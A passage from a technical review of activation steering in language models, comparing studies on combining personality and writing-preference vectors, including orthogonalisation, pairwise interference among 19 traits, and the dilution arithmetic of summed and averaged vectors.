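Gram–Schmidt hardly changes vectors that are already almost orthogonal, so its small effect on them is also unsurprising. The small effect is more informative for the ad hoc list, where there was more overlap to remove.

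### How side effects survive orthogonal vectors

The arithmetic above is part of the explanation, since an orthogonalised vector can still push along another trait's original direction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests whether it is the whole explanation by subtracting the direction of an untargeted behaviour from the steering vector at every layer, which leaves no push along that direction. The vector still produced the targeted behaviour, but it also produced the untargeted one, at rates of up to 80%.

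Vectors that are almost orthogonal without any correction can also have similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) covers five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others too. The paper interprets this as different vectors pushing the model toward the same general behaviour, which it calls agency.

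Orthogonal changes can still have overlapping effects because later layers transform everything that reaches them. Two changes that are orthogonal at layer 12 may both activate the same process at layer 20, such as one that makes the text more confident. Bhandari and colleagues' vectors may have a problem even at the layer where they are added. Each vector blends directions from many layers, so two vectors can be orthogonal even if the trait directions at that layer are not.

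A trait's direction can also change while the model runs. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors again after prompting the model with a persona, and finds that a trait such as assertiveness has different directions in different personas. If a steering vector changes the persona in a similar way, vectors that were orthogonal in the default assistant may overlap once one of them is applied.

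In Bhandari and colleagues' results, raising openness also made Llama more conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and less neurotic. These side effects are all socially desirable, and the researchers describe them as movement along a broader social axis. The original cosines fit this description. If we reverse the neuroticism vector to point towards calm, all ten are positive and average 0.39.

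Orthogonalisation weakens such a shared direction but doesn't remove it. Suppose that all five vectors have a cosine of 0.39 with one another, and that their average represents the desirable style. Each vector has a cosine of 0.72 with that average. Löwdin's method makes the vectors orthogonal to one another, but each still has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the average. All five therefore still make the text more desirable, at more than 60% of the original strength. Subtracting the average from every vector would remove the shared direction, but the vectors would no longer be orthogonal, because they would have a cosine of −0.25 with one another.

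Scoring can add to the correlation between traits. Bhandari and colleagues' published averages suggest that the judge scored the same eight to ten answers for all five traits. Nearly all the averages are multiples of a tenth under openness steering and of an eighth or a ninth under steering for the other traits, which matches the number of questionnaire items for each steered trait. Under openness steering, the neuroticism score would therefore have come from answers to questions about openness. A general bias for or against an answer might then shift several trait scores together.

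Some of the side effects, however, are visible in the model's output. In an example from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the researchers steered a model toward low conscientiousness and asked it about writing an essay. The model planned to copy from the internet and play video games, which is careless, but it also wrote "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things!", which a reader would probably call anxious too.

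Questionnaires that ask the model to rate itself have a different problem, which is that the model tends to agree with statements whatever their content. *Personality in weight space*, a website about 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, reports that the unmodified model's ratings on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire average 4.00, where 3 is neutral. Agreement raises the openness score on eight of the ten openness items and lowers it on the other two. If steering made the model agree one point more with every item, its openness score would rise by 0.6 and its extraversion and neuroticism scores by 0.25 each, even though no trait had changed. This can't explain why neuroticism fell in Bhandari and colleagues' results, since more agreement would have raised it.

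### Orthogonal coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues keep the original vectors and use new coordinates instead of making the vectors orthogonal. Any activation in the plane of two trait vectors u and v can be written as z₁u + z₂v. They treat z₁ and z₂ as separate controls, as if their axes were orthogonal.

Making the trait vectors orthogonal removed some of the interference between warmth and sycophancy. When the researchers steered for more warmth and less sycophancy, the model scored 42.0 for warmth with the orthogonal vectors, compared with 30.0 with the original ones, and its sycophancy score was the same. The model was still considerably colder than without steering, when it scored 61.5.

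It is unclear why the additive version helped. Increasing z₁ by 1 adds u to the activation, exactly as ordinary steering does, so the new coordinates alone change nothing. The improvement probably comes from different step sizes.

The other version differs from ordinary steering because it sets z₁ and z₂ to chosen values, however large they were before. It raised warmth to 43.0. Ogasawara and colleagues also tested it in Llama-2-7B on pairs of vectors with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, such as the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs. They measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the strength of the other, so less variation is better.

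| Method | Variation caused by the other trait |
|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting the measured trait first, then the other | 0.98 |
| Setting the other trait first, then the measured one | 0.36 |
| Setting both at once in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

Setting one trait after the other favours the trait set last. The new coordinates treat both traits equally, but their result of 0.83 is higher than 0.67, the average of the two sequential results. Most of the improvement over addition therefore comes from setting positions, and the coordinates mainly remove the effect of order.

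Ghasemi and colleagues also use orthogonal axes without making the traits orthogonal. They find orthogonal axes for the space that the trait vectors span, and split each activation into a part inside this space and a part outside it. The method leaves the outside part unchanged and rotates the inside part towards a weighted sum of the original trait directions. Traits that the current token already shows get no weight in this sum.

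In Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of personality traits scored 3.44 out of 10 with this method and an optional extra push, compared with 1.69 for addition at a calibrated strength and 1.66 without steering. Coherence was 90 out of 100, compared with 84 for addition. The target still contains the overlapping trait directions, so these results are not evidence for orthogonal vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rotation, which leaves the activation's length unchanged and can therefore act at every layer without the pushes building up.

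### Why PERSONA's side effects were smaller

PERSONA's vectors also overlapped, and Feng and colleagues did not orthogonalise them. Yet the side effects they measured were mostly a quarter of the intended effect or less. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Feng and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B |
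| Source of the vectors | The model's own answers to opposite prompts | Texts with high or low trait labels |
| Layers | One | Vectors blended across layers, added at two |
| Comparison | Mostly steered against unsteered | Steered up against steered down |
| Side effects reported | A few selected pairs | Every trait on every other trait |
| Judge's scale | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5 |

The choice of comparison may explain much of the disagreement. Bhandari and colleagues found that more openness goes with less neuroticism and more conscientiousness. Before Feng and colleagues added the inventive vector, nervousness was already only 13.0 out of 100 and carelessness 2.8. Neither score could fall much further, so this test could hardly have shown either side effect.

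Llama's neuroticism score also had little room to fall. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the unsteered model scored 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1. If its score was similar in the later experiments, raising openness could have lowered neuroticism by only about 0.6. Most of the 3.5-point difference must then come from the other half of the comparison, where lowering openness made the model more neurotic. PERSONA's composition test did not include subtracting the inventive vector.

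A starting score near the limit can't fully explain why extraversion changed so little. Feng and colleagues also subtracted the compassionate vector, and extraversion fell by only 0.8 points from 85.0, although it had plenty of room to fall. The outgoing vector was active at the same time and may have kept extraversion high. On Llama, by contrast, steering agreeableness with orthogonal vectors still changed extraversion by 2.4 points, about two thirds as much as it changed agreeableness.

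The two studies also differ on how much steering towards neuroticism lowers conscientiousness. At a coefficient of 2, PERSONA's nervous vector raised carelessness 18% as much as nervousness, though carelessness had room to rise much further. On Llama, steering neuroticism with Löwdin's vectors raised neuroticism by 3.3 points and lowered conscientiousness by 2.5, or 77% as much. The difference could come from how the vectors were extracted, since Feng and colleagues used the same questions for a trait and its opposite, while texts labelled as neurotic may also be disorganised. It could also come from the judge, if it scored every trait from the same few answers. Running both sets of vectors on one model, in both directions and with separate questions for each trait, would show which explanation is right.

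## All 171 pairs of 19 traits steered together

Zeng and colleagues measured how often a pair of vectors fails by steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs from a list of 19 traits. The list contains the Big Five, the seven traits from *Persona Vectors* (such as evil, sycophantic, humorous and impolite) and seven more, including angry, sarcastic, sombre and loquacious. Feng and colleagues reported composition scores for two pairs of traits, and Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so neither study shows how often pairs fail.

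They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest value in their single-trait tests. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each trait from 0 to 100.

### Labels for traits and pairs

Zeng and colleagues first labelled each trait by its score without steering and by its gain, the rise in score from coefficient 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tested.

| Label | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
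|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 traits were steerable, three were natural and none was intractable. The natural ones are probably agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquaciousness, because these appear in Zeng and colleagues' examples of pairs with a natural trait.

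The pair labels depend on how much each trait loses, meaning its highest score when steered alone minus its score in the pair:

- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points.
- It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points.
- It is destructive if both traits lose more than 20 points.

These definitions overlap. Suppose two traits each score 95 alone, and 70 and 60 together. Both lost more than 20 points, so the pair is destructive, but it also meets the definition of dominant. Other pairs fit no definition. If one trait falls from 60 to 45 and the other from 80 to 75, the losses are small, but one score is below 50. Zeng and colleagues still gave each of the 171 pairs exactly one label, and they don't explain how they settled such cases.

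### Which pairs worked

Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. Zeng and colleagues report that all three pairs of natural traits were constructive, and that of the 48 pairs of a natural and a steerable trait, 26 were constructive and 22 dominant. By subtraction, the other 120 pairs included 35 constructive, 45 dominant and all 40 destructive pairs.

| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
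|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

The bottom row matters most for building a personality, because a developer mainly needs vectors for traits that the model doesn't already show. Only 29% of the pairs in that row were constructive. One trait dominated in 37.5% of them, and both traits lost much of their strength in 33%.

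The constructive pairs include agreeable with conscientious and conscientious with loquacious. The destructive pairs include evil with sarcastic, evil with angry and evil with sycophantic. Impolite, angry and sarcastic each appeared in many destructive pairs. Zeng and colleagues don't say which trait dominated in a pair, so we don't know, for example, whether impoliteness suppressed agreeableness or the other way round.

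The named failures are hard to explain by incompatibility between the traits. A film villain can be both evil and sarcastic, and a flatterer can have malicious intentions. Zeng and colleagues included traits that they expected to clash, such as sombre and humorous, but two of their three examples of destructive pairs combine two hostile traits.

The published averages also suggest that the labels did not strictly follow the thresholds. A constructive pair needs at least 50 points for each trait, or at least 100 in total. The 64 constructive pairs averaged 106.1, or 102.9 without the three pairs of natural traits. Of the remaining 61 pairs, 26 combine a high-scoring natural trait with a steerable one. If those 26 averaged at least 118.9, the average for all mixed pairs, then the 35 constructive pairs of steerable traits averaged no more than 91, which is below the required 100.

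The thresholds could still hold, but only if the dominant mixed pairs had an average combined score of at least 133 and the constructive ones at most 107. It would be strange for pairs with one suppressed trait to score higher. More likely, Zeng and colleagues counted some pairs as constructive because the losses were small, even though one trait scored below 50. In that case, fewer than 29% of steerable pairs showed both traits clearly.

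Zeng and colleagues scored each pair in a single run. In the single-trait tests, scores at the highest coefficient typically varied by about 17 points around their average, and each average used about 200 answers. If the pair tests were of similar size, chance would mainly affect pairs close to a threshold. The choice of thresholds could matter more, and the researchers report varying them only for single traits.

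### Whether natural traits act as anchors

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor. They say that steering a pair with a natural trait may suppress the steerable partner but never both traits, while pairs without one can collapse.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A natural trait scores highly without its vector, whereas a steerable trait depends on its vector for much of its score. As an invented example, suppose a natural trait scores 85 without steering and 90 with it, and a steerable trait scores 10 without steering and 80 with it. If the two vectors cancelled completely, both traits would return to their unsteered scores. The natural trait would lose 5 points and the steerable trait 70, so the pair would count as dominant, with the natural trait as the apparent winner.

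Likewise, if neither vector had any effect in the pair, two natural traits would still count as constructive, and two steerable traits would count as destructive whenever each vector had added more than 20 points alone. The number of destructive pairs with a natural trait would therefore be zero even if the vectors had no effect in the pair.

Earlier experiments support the idea that such traits have little steering effect to lose. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that steering had little effect on traits with already extreme scores, such as agreeableness at 4.2 out of 5. Feng and colleagues' compassionate vector likewise had almost no room to raise agreeableness.

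None of the 48 mixed pairs lost both traits. This is informative because a natural trait can still count as lost if its partner's vector pushes it well below its usual level, as an angry vector could do to agreeableness. But these pairs all involve the same three natural traits, so they are much weaker evidence than 48 independent tests. Loquaciousness is also a doubtful case, because a judge may score incoherent rambling highly.

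The average sums help to show whether a natural trait "anchors" a pair only by keeping its own score high, or also by keeping its partner's score from falling. Pairs of natural traits had an average sum of 171.5, or 85.8 per trait. In pairs of steerable traits, each trait averaged 35.5. If the type of partner made no difference, a mixed pair would average 85.8 + 35.5 = 121.3. The actual figure was 118.9. The natural trait therefore seems to raise the sum through its own high score, with steerable traits scoring no higher beside a natural partner than beside another steerable trait, unless natural traits lost points in mixed pairs that their partners gained.

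A fairer test would apply the steerable vector without the natural one and score both traits. If agreeableness stayed as high as with both vectors, its own vector would have contributed nothing, and we would learn little about composition from the pair.

### Whether cosine similarity predicted the result

Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine of the three groups. Their cosines should have been negative if the pairs failed because their vectors pointed in opposite directions.

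| Result | Average cosine | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.13 | 106.1 |
| Dominant | −0.02 | 85.1 |
| Destructive | 0.24 | 56.3 |

Vectors with a positive cosine reinforce each other, so cancellation at layer 20 can't explain the typical destructive pair, although it may explain individual ones. The hostile traits probably raise the average cosine, because they often appear in destructive pairs and their vectors are likely to share a direction.

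The average cosines don't give a useful rule for choosing pairs, because constructive pairs fall between the other two groups and neither a low nor a high cosine marks a safe combination. Zeng and colleagues call cosine similarity "useful but insufficient" and recommend testing pairs directly. They don't report how widely the cosines varied within each group, so it's unclear how often a prediction based on them would be wrong.

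### Whether the push was too large

Two vectors at a coefficient of 2.5 may disturb the model too much. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at increasing strengths. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Personality traits and harmful tendencies such as deception reached lower peaks than styles or stock characters, and weakened sooner. If a trait is already near its peak, a second vector pushing in the same direction could lower its score. This would fit the positive cosines between the vectors in the destructive pairs.

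Trait scores also peak at different coefficients for different vectors. In tests by Ogasawara and colleagues, the power-seeking score peaked at a coefficient of about 0.5 and then fell. They therefore find each vector's useful range separately and rescale it so that 1 is the strongest useful setting for that trait. Zeng and colleagues used 2.5 for every vector, which may have been moderate for some traits and excessive for others.

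This could also distort the measured losses. Zeng and colleagues compare the pair score with each trait's "single-trait maximum". If that means the best score at any coefficient, a trait that scores 85 at a coefficient of 1.5 and 62 at 2.5 has already lost 23 points when steered at 2.5, before the second vector is added. A pair of such traits would count as destructive even if they had no effect on each other.

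Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Persona Dosing*. They steered the same model at about the same layer with one vector at a time. For seven of the 19 traits, they recorded the highest trait score at which average coherence was still at least 75 out of 100. They also trained a small network that bases its changes on a description of the trait and the current activation.

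| Trait | Added vector | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 3.3 | 71.5 |
| Impolite | 29.5 | 65.6 |
| Apathetic | 62.3 | 73.2 |
| Humorous | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| Sycophantic | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| Optimistic | 97.7 | 94.9 |
| Hallucinating | 98.7 | 88.1 |

All three destructive pairs that Zeng and colleagues name include evil. To lose more than 20 points, evil must have scored above 20 when steered alone. In Jin and colleagues' tests, adding a vector never raised the evil score above 20 while coherence stayed at 75 or above. The evil vector was therefore probably damaging the text before Zeng and colleagues added a second vector. The same may be true of impoliteness, which also appeared in many destructive pairs. The results for the trained network show that the model can write coherent text with both traits, so the limitation lies in the fixed vectors.

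The two studies used different judges, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. Zeng and colleagues labeled their pairs using only the trait scores, so they could check this explanation by also scoring coherence. If the destructive pairs were mostly incoherent, the 40 failures would reflect steering strength more than conflicts between traits.

However, reducing the strength might not preserve both traits. Ghasemi and colleagues chose the largest coefficient that kept the output coherent for each trait or combination. The table shows how much plain addition at these coefficients raised the average trait score (from 0 to 10) for five traits, including evil, humorous and sycophantic.

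| Model | Gain with one trait | Gain per trait with two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.60 | 0.03 |

Weaker steering prevented broken text in all three models but did not reliably preserve the traits. The Llama models kept 59% and 72% of the single-trait gain, while Qwen2.5-7B kept almost none. Qwen3-8B is a newer model from the same family, but it may behave differently.

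Differences in vector length could also explain some of the dominant pairs, because Zeng and colleagues did not rescale their vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest trait vector was 1.4 times as long as the shortest at layer 14 and 1.6 times as long at layer 21. These differences are modest, but they could determine which of two similar traits dominates.

The missing control with random vectors would help distinguish these explanations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran random and shuffled controls for single traits. They also scaled each vector to a fraction of the residual stream's average length, so that a given coefficient meant the same relative push at different stages of training.

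Zeng and colleagues could check whether a random vector reduces sarcasm as much as the evil vector does. Repeating the original pairs at coefficients of 1 and 1.5 would show how many of the 40 destructive pairs fail at strengths a developer would use.

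## From one writing preference to four at once

Zeng and colleagues' experiment stopped at pairs. In July 2026, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown published results for up to four vectors at once in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They defined 39 writing preferences, extracted steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that expression of the preferences weakened as they added more vectors. Part of this decline comes from averaging the vectors and would occur even if the preferences didn't interfere with each other.

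### Style and character

The preferences include using emojis, replacing "and" with an ampersand, rhyming, and writing in the style of a tweet or a screenplay. Most concern style, though a few, such as writing assertively or being sharply critical, are closer to character traits.

The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about traits such as honesty and tact. Honesty depends on what a text says, while a preference for emojis can be satisfied by adding a few to any text. Some styles also conflict over the form of the whole text, as when a tweet has little room for headers and sub-headers. Character traits conflict in this way less often. But vectors are added in the same way for both, and Bas and Novak found that single vectors could raise styles further than personality traits. If style vectors combine poorly, there is little reason to expect character vectors to combine more easily.

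### Four ways of combining

Subbiah and colleagues first tuned each vector v_k on its own, choosing layer 16 or layer 20 and a coefficient α_k. They then compared four ways of combining vectors. Here u_k is v_k rescaled to length 1.

- Orthogonalised sum: remove the first vector's direction from the second by Gram–Schmidt, which gives v₂′, and add α₁v₁ + α₂v₂′ at the layer both share.
- Different layers: add α₁v₁ at the first vector's layer and α₂v₂ at the second's. If both have the same layer, the second moves down by one.
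- Mean of tuned vectors: add (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2 at the layer both share.
- Mean of unit vectors: add α(u₁ + … + u_n)/n at one fixed layer, with the same α for every preference.

The orthogonalised sum and the mean of tuned vectors require both vectors to use the same layer. When the tuned layers differ, both methods reduce to the different-layers method, so the first three methods are identical for those pairs. Any real differences between their average scores come from the pairs that share a layer.

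When averaging unit vectors, Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the average length of the steering vectors at the chosen layer. This gave an α of 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 for Qwen, and 4 and 8 for Llama. With two preferences, each unit vector is multiplied by half of α, which is about the same as adding a steering vector of average length with a coefficient of 1.

### Two preferences at once

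The two-preference test used the same setting and judge as the extraction, so the change of task discussed below did not affect it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the fifth column compares the two preferences' average score when steered together with their average when each is steered alone.

| Model | Method | First preference | Second preference | Change from steering alone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
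| Qwen | Orthogonalised sum | 45.2 | 48.3 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| | Different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| | Mean of tuned vectors | 43.2 | 47.6 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| | Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| | Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalised sum | 63.9 | 49.0 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| | Different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
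| | Mean of tuned vectors | 61.9 | 42.8 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| | Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| | Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points. Adding the losses back gives single-preference averages of about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama, so the losses ranged from 22% to 52%. Subbiah and colleagues treat a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent. By that standard, only the unit-vector methods produced acceptable text on average, and the best of them for Qwen only just passed.

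The orthogonalised sum had the smallest loss on Llama, but its text was often incoherent, and on Qwen it had the lowest coherence of all. This is not surprising, because Bhandari and colleagues' results showed that orthogonal vectors can still interact in later layers. The table doesn't isolate the effect of removing the overlap, because it includes no plain sum at a shared layer. The mean of tuned vectors is not a substitute, since it also halves both coefficients.

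Subbiah and colleagues suggest that placing vectors at different layers amplifies both effects at once and makes the text incoherent. The scores for the mean of tuned vectors are consistent with this. The average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two, so averaging at a shared layer should not make the text incoherent if neither vector does so alone. The low coherence of the mean of tuned vectors on Qwen, 47.9, may therefore come mostly from the pairs with different layers, where both vectors keep their full strength. Hoppe and colleagues' explanation would also apply to these pairs, because the second vector was not prepared for activations that the first had already changed.

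An earlier experiment worked better when each vector was applied at a different layer. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) first combined five vectors into one in Llama-2-7B-chat. The experiment tried both sums and means, with and without tuned coefficients, and both added and subtracted the combined vector. Only myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, showed substantial effects in the intended direction. When each vector was instead applied at its own layer, from 11 to 15, myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as with single vectors. Agreeableness and anti-immigration views changed less, and more erratically.

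The two studies measured different things. van der Weij and colleagues asked questions with two possible answers, and a model can pick the intended answer even if it would write a poor paragraph. They also checked how well the steered model predicted ordinary text, and its accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at moderate steering strength. But predicting the next word of existing text is easier than writing coherent text, because the model's earlier mistakes don't accumulate when it is only predicting.

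*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) found a milder loss when it varied the strengths of vectors for cuisine and age together. Both effects followed the expected pattern and weakened only slightly when the other vector was strong. But these two had the least overlap among five preferences, so this was a favourable case.

### The arithmetic of sums and means

Suppose that n trait vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Their mean is

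m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n)/n.

The mean m pushes the first trait by m · u₁ = 1/n, because the other vectors have no component in that direction. The squared length of the mean is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so its length is 1/√n. A plain sum is n times as large, so it pushes each trait by 1 and has length √n.

For n = 4, the options are:

| Combination of four vectors | Push on each trait | Total length |
|---|---|---|
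| Mean | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mean rescaled to length 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain sum | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A single vector has a push of 1 and a length of 1. When four orthogonal vectors share one coefficient, the push on each trait is always half the total length, so no coefficient can keep both at 1. A developer has to accept weaker traits, a larger disturbance to the model, or some of both.

Overlap matters more as the number of vectors grows. If every pair has cosine c, the plain sum pushes each trait by 1 + (n − 1)c. At c = −0.2, two traits each keep 0.8 of their push, but four keep only 0.4. Averaging the four vectors instead of summing them reduces the push to 0.1. A cosine that causes little cancellation in a pair can cause serious cancellation in a larger combination.

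Subbiah and colleagues kept α fixed as they added preferences. The table shows what the formulas give for Qwen at layer 20, where α was 58, assuming the vectors are orthogonal.

| Number of preferences | Push on each preference | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 29 | 41 |
| 3 | 19 | 33 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 29 |

Going from two preferences to four halves the push on each. If scores rose in proportion to the push, each preference would lose half its gain even without interference. The actual loss could be larger, because scores often don't rise in proportion. For instance, halving the coefficient of Feng and colleagues' nervous vector from 2 to 1 removed 61% of its effect. So the smaller push might explain the entire decline of the unit-vector methods.

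By the same calculation, adding more unit vectors to the mean makes the total change smaller, which presumably explains the otherwise odd rise in coherence as Subbiah and colleagues added more. They suggest raising α with the number of preferences. To keep the total length at 58 with four orthogonal vectors, α would have to be 116. To apply each preference at full strength, it would have to be 232.

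When each vector is applied at a different layer, it keeps its tuned coefficient, so dilution can't explain the decline. Dilution also explains little of the decline with the orthogonalised sum, where a vector loses only its overlap with earlier ones. With both methods, the text became incoherent as the number of preferences grew. This suggests that the total change was too large, but a conflict between particular preferences could also be the cause.

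### From the extraction setting to summaries and emails

The test with up to four preferences also changed the task. Subbiah and colleagues extracted the vectors from positive and negative examples of each style, then applied them while the model summarised articles and wrote emails from notes. They measured each vector's transfer gap, its score in the extraction setting minus its score in the new task. The gap varied widely between preferences, and some vectors lost much of their effect. They conclude that transfer depends on how natural the preference is in the new task. For example, hyperbole probably suits a summary less than an answer to an open question, because a summary has to follow its source.

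This loss also lowers the scores for combinations, because a vector that barely works alone in an email will not work better when combined with three others. The four-preference scores therefore can't be compared directly with the two-preference table, which comes from the extraction setting. To isolate the effect of adding vectors, the four-preference scores have to be compared with the scores for one preference on the same summaries and emails.

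A vector sometimes keeps more of its effect when the task changes. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) extracted vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and used them to steer summaries in thirteen models. They could control sentiment, topic and readability, but toxicity appeared only at high steering strengths.

Their results also show the risk of compensating for a weak vector with a larger coefficient. At coefficients above about 2, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering and then repeated words associated with it. A coherence judge would detect the repetition but could easily miss the invented facts.

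### Four preferences at once

The summaries and emails come from PLUME, a benchmark for writing assistants from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025). Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues gave each simulated user several preferences. They chose preferences that models don't follow by default and, as far as possible, avoided combinations that overlap or contradict each other. A judge scores each preference from −2, if the text clearly contradicts it, to 2, if the text clearly shows it. A score of 0 means the text does neither.

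With four preferences, most of Subbiah and colleagues' methods scored zero or below. Only the unit-vector methods remained substantially coherent. The mean of unit vectors at layer 20 gave the best balance for Qwen, while the mean of tuned vectors seemed best for Llama.

A score of zero is poor, but the vectors may still have had an effect. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored −1.12 on summaries and −0.97 on emails without any information about the user's preferences. It probably scores below zero because the judge treats a plain text as contradicting a request for, say, rhyme. A score of zero would therefore be an improvement of about one point, and even a combination that scored −0.5 might have moved the text in the intended direction.

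The vectors fare much worse against prompting. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put a user's true preferences in the prompt, the same Qwen model scored 1.75 on summaries and 1.95 on emails, so the model can combine the preferences in these sets in one text. These scores come from a separate experiment, but the difference is too large for small changes in set-up to explain.

A prompt could also reduce the strength that each vector needs. In Braun and colleagues' tests on Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 required a coefficient of about 1.5 with steering alone and 0.5 with a matching prompt. If a similar reduction held for several preferences at once, prompting could offset much of the dilution from averaging three or four vectors. Braun and colleagues did not test this, because they steered only one property at a time.

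### What to hold constant

Whether preferences interfere and how many a model can express at once are separate questions that need different tests. A test of interference should keep the steering strength for each preference, the total length of the combined vector, the layer and the task the same. A researcher could measure the effect of one preference vector at a fixed strength alongside three random vectors, then replace the random vectors with three other preference vectors. If the random vectors are orthogonal to the first vector and both sets of three have sums of equal length, any further loss in the first vector's effect must come from the directions of the added preferences, including their overlap with the first.

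Vectors of equal length may not have equal effects. Ogasawara and colleagues object to scaling vectors by a group average, because the strength of one trait then depends on which others are in the group. Subbiah and colleagues' α has this drawback, since it comes from the average length of their vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid it by calibrating each vector separately.

To measure how many preferences a model can express, one should instead hold coherence constant and retune the strength for each combination. Ghasemi and colleagues came close to this by choosing the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. Their five conversational tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) are closer to writing preferences than to character. The table shows the gain from plain addition over the unsteered model, on a scale from 0 to 10.

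| Model | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Coherence stayed between 84 and 88 throughout, but steering toward two tones at once kept only about a third of the gain from steering toward one. If the combined vector had stayed the same length and scores had risen in proportion to steering strength, two orthogonal vectors would each have kept 71% of the gain, and three would each have kept 58%. For character traits such as deception and empathy, the gains with three vectors were 0.41, 0.05 and 0.35 in the same three models.

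Some of the decline probably comes from the scoring. In Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered score was 3.80 for single tones, 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triples. Each tone appears equally often in singles, pairs and triples, so these averages should be nearly equal. The judge rated all the tones in a combination together, and may have given higher scores when rating several at once. That would leave less room for steering to raise the score. Scoring each tone in a separate request would remove this problem.

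Larger combinations did no better. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain addition scored 4.64 with four tones and 4.58 with five, while Ghasemi and colleagues' rotation method scored 5.16 and 4.90. The unsteered model scored 5.16 with three tones. If its score was similar with four and five, addition weakened the tones on average and rotation no longer helped.

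## Adding two vectors compared with extracting one for the combination

Subbiah and colleagues built every combination from vectors for single preferences. A researcher can also extract one vector for the combination, for example by contrasting answers that are both honest and tactful with answers that are neither. Extracting the traits separately loses nothing if this joint vector equals the sum of the honesty and tact vectors. Otherwise, the sum may lack something that the joint vector contains.

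### Measuring what the sum leaves out

Suppose that honesty alone changes the average activation by H and tact alone changes it by T. Answers with both traits may contain a further change I, for interaction. They might, for instance, follow each criticism with a suggestion, which blunt answers and flattering answers rarely do. The joint vector is then

H + T + I,

and the sum of the single vectors is exact only if I is zero.

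To test this, one fits the joint vector as a weighted sum of the single ones, as in the sycophancy example, and measures the length of what remains, the residual. Here is an example with invented vectors of length 1:

honesty = (1, 0, 0), tact = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), joint = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6).

Honesty and tact have a cosine of −0.6, as in the first worked example. The joint vector has a cosine of 0.48 with honesty and 0.224 with tact, so the best weights solve

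w_H − 0.6w_T = 0.48 and −0.6w_H + w_T = 0.224.

This gives w_H = 0.96 and w_T = 0.8. The weighted sum is (0.48, 0.64, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 0.6). The single vectors account for 64% of the joint vector's squared length, and no choice of coefficients can account for the other 36%.

The residual may be essential to the combination, or it may be noise or an irrelevant difference such as length. Finding out would require steering separately with the joint vector, the weighted sum scaled to the same norm, and the residual alone.

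### Twelve pairs of Jungian functions

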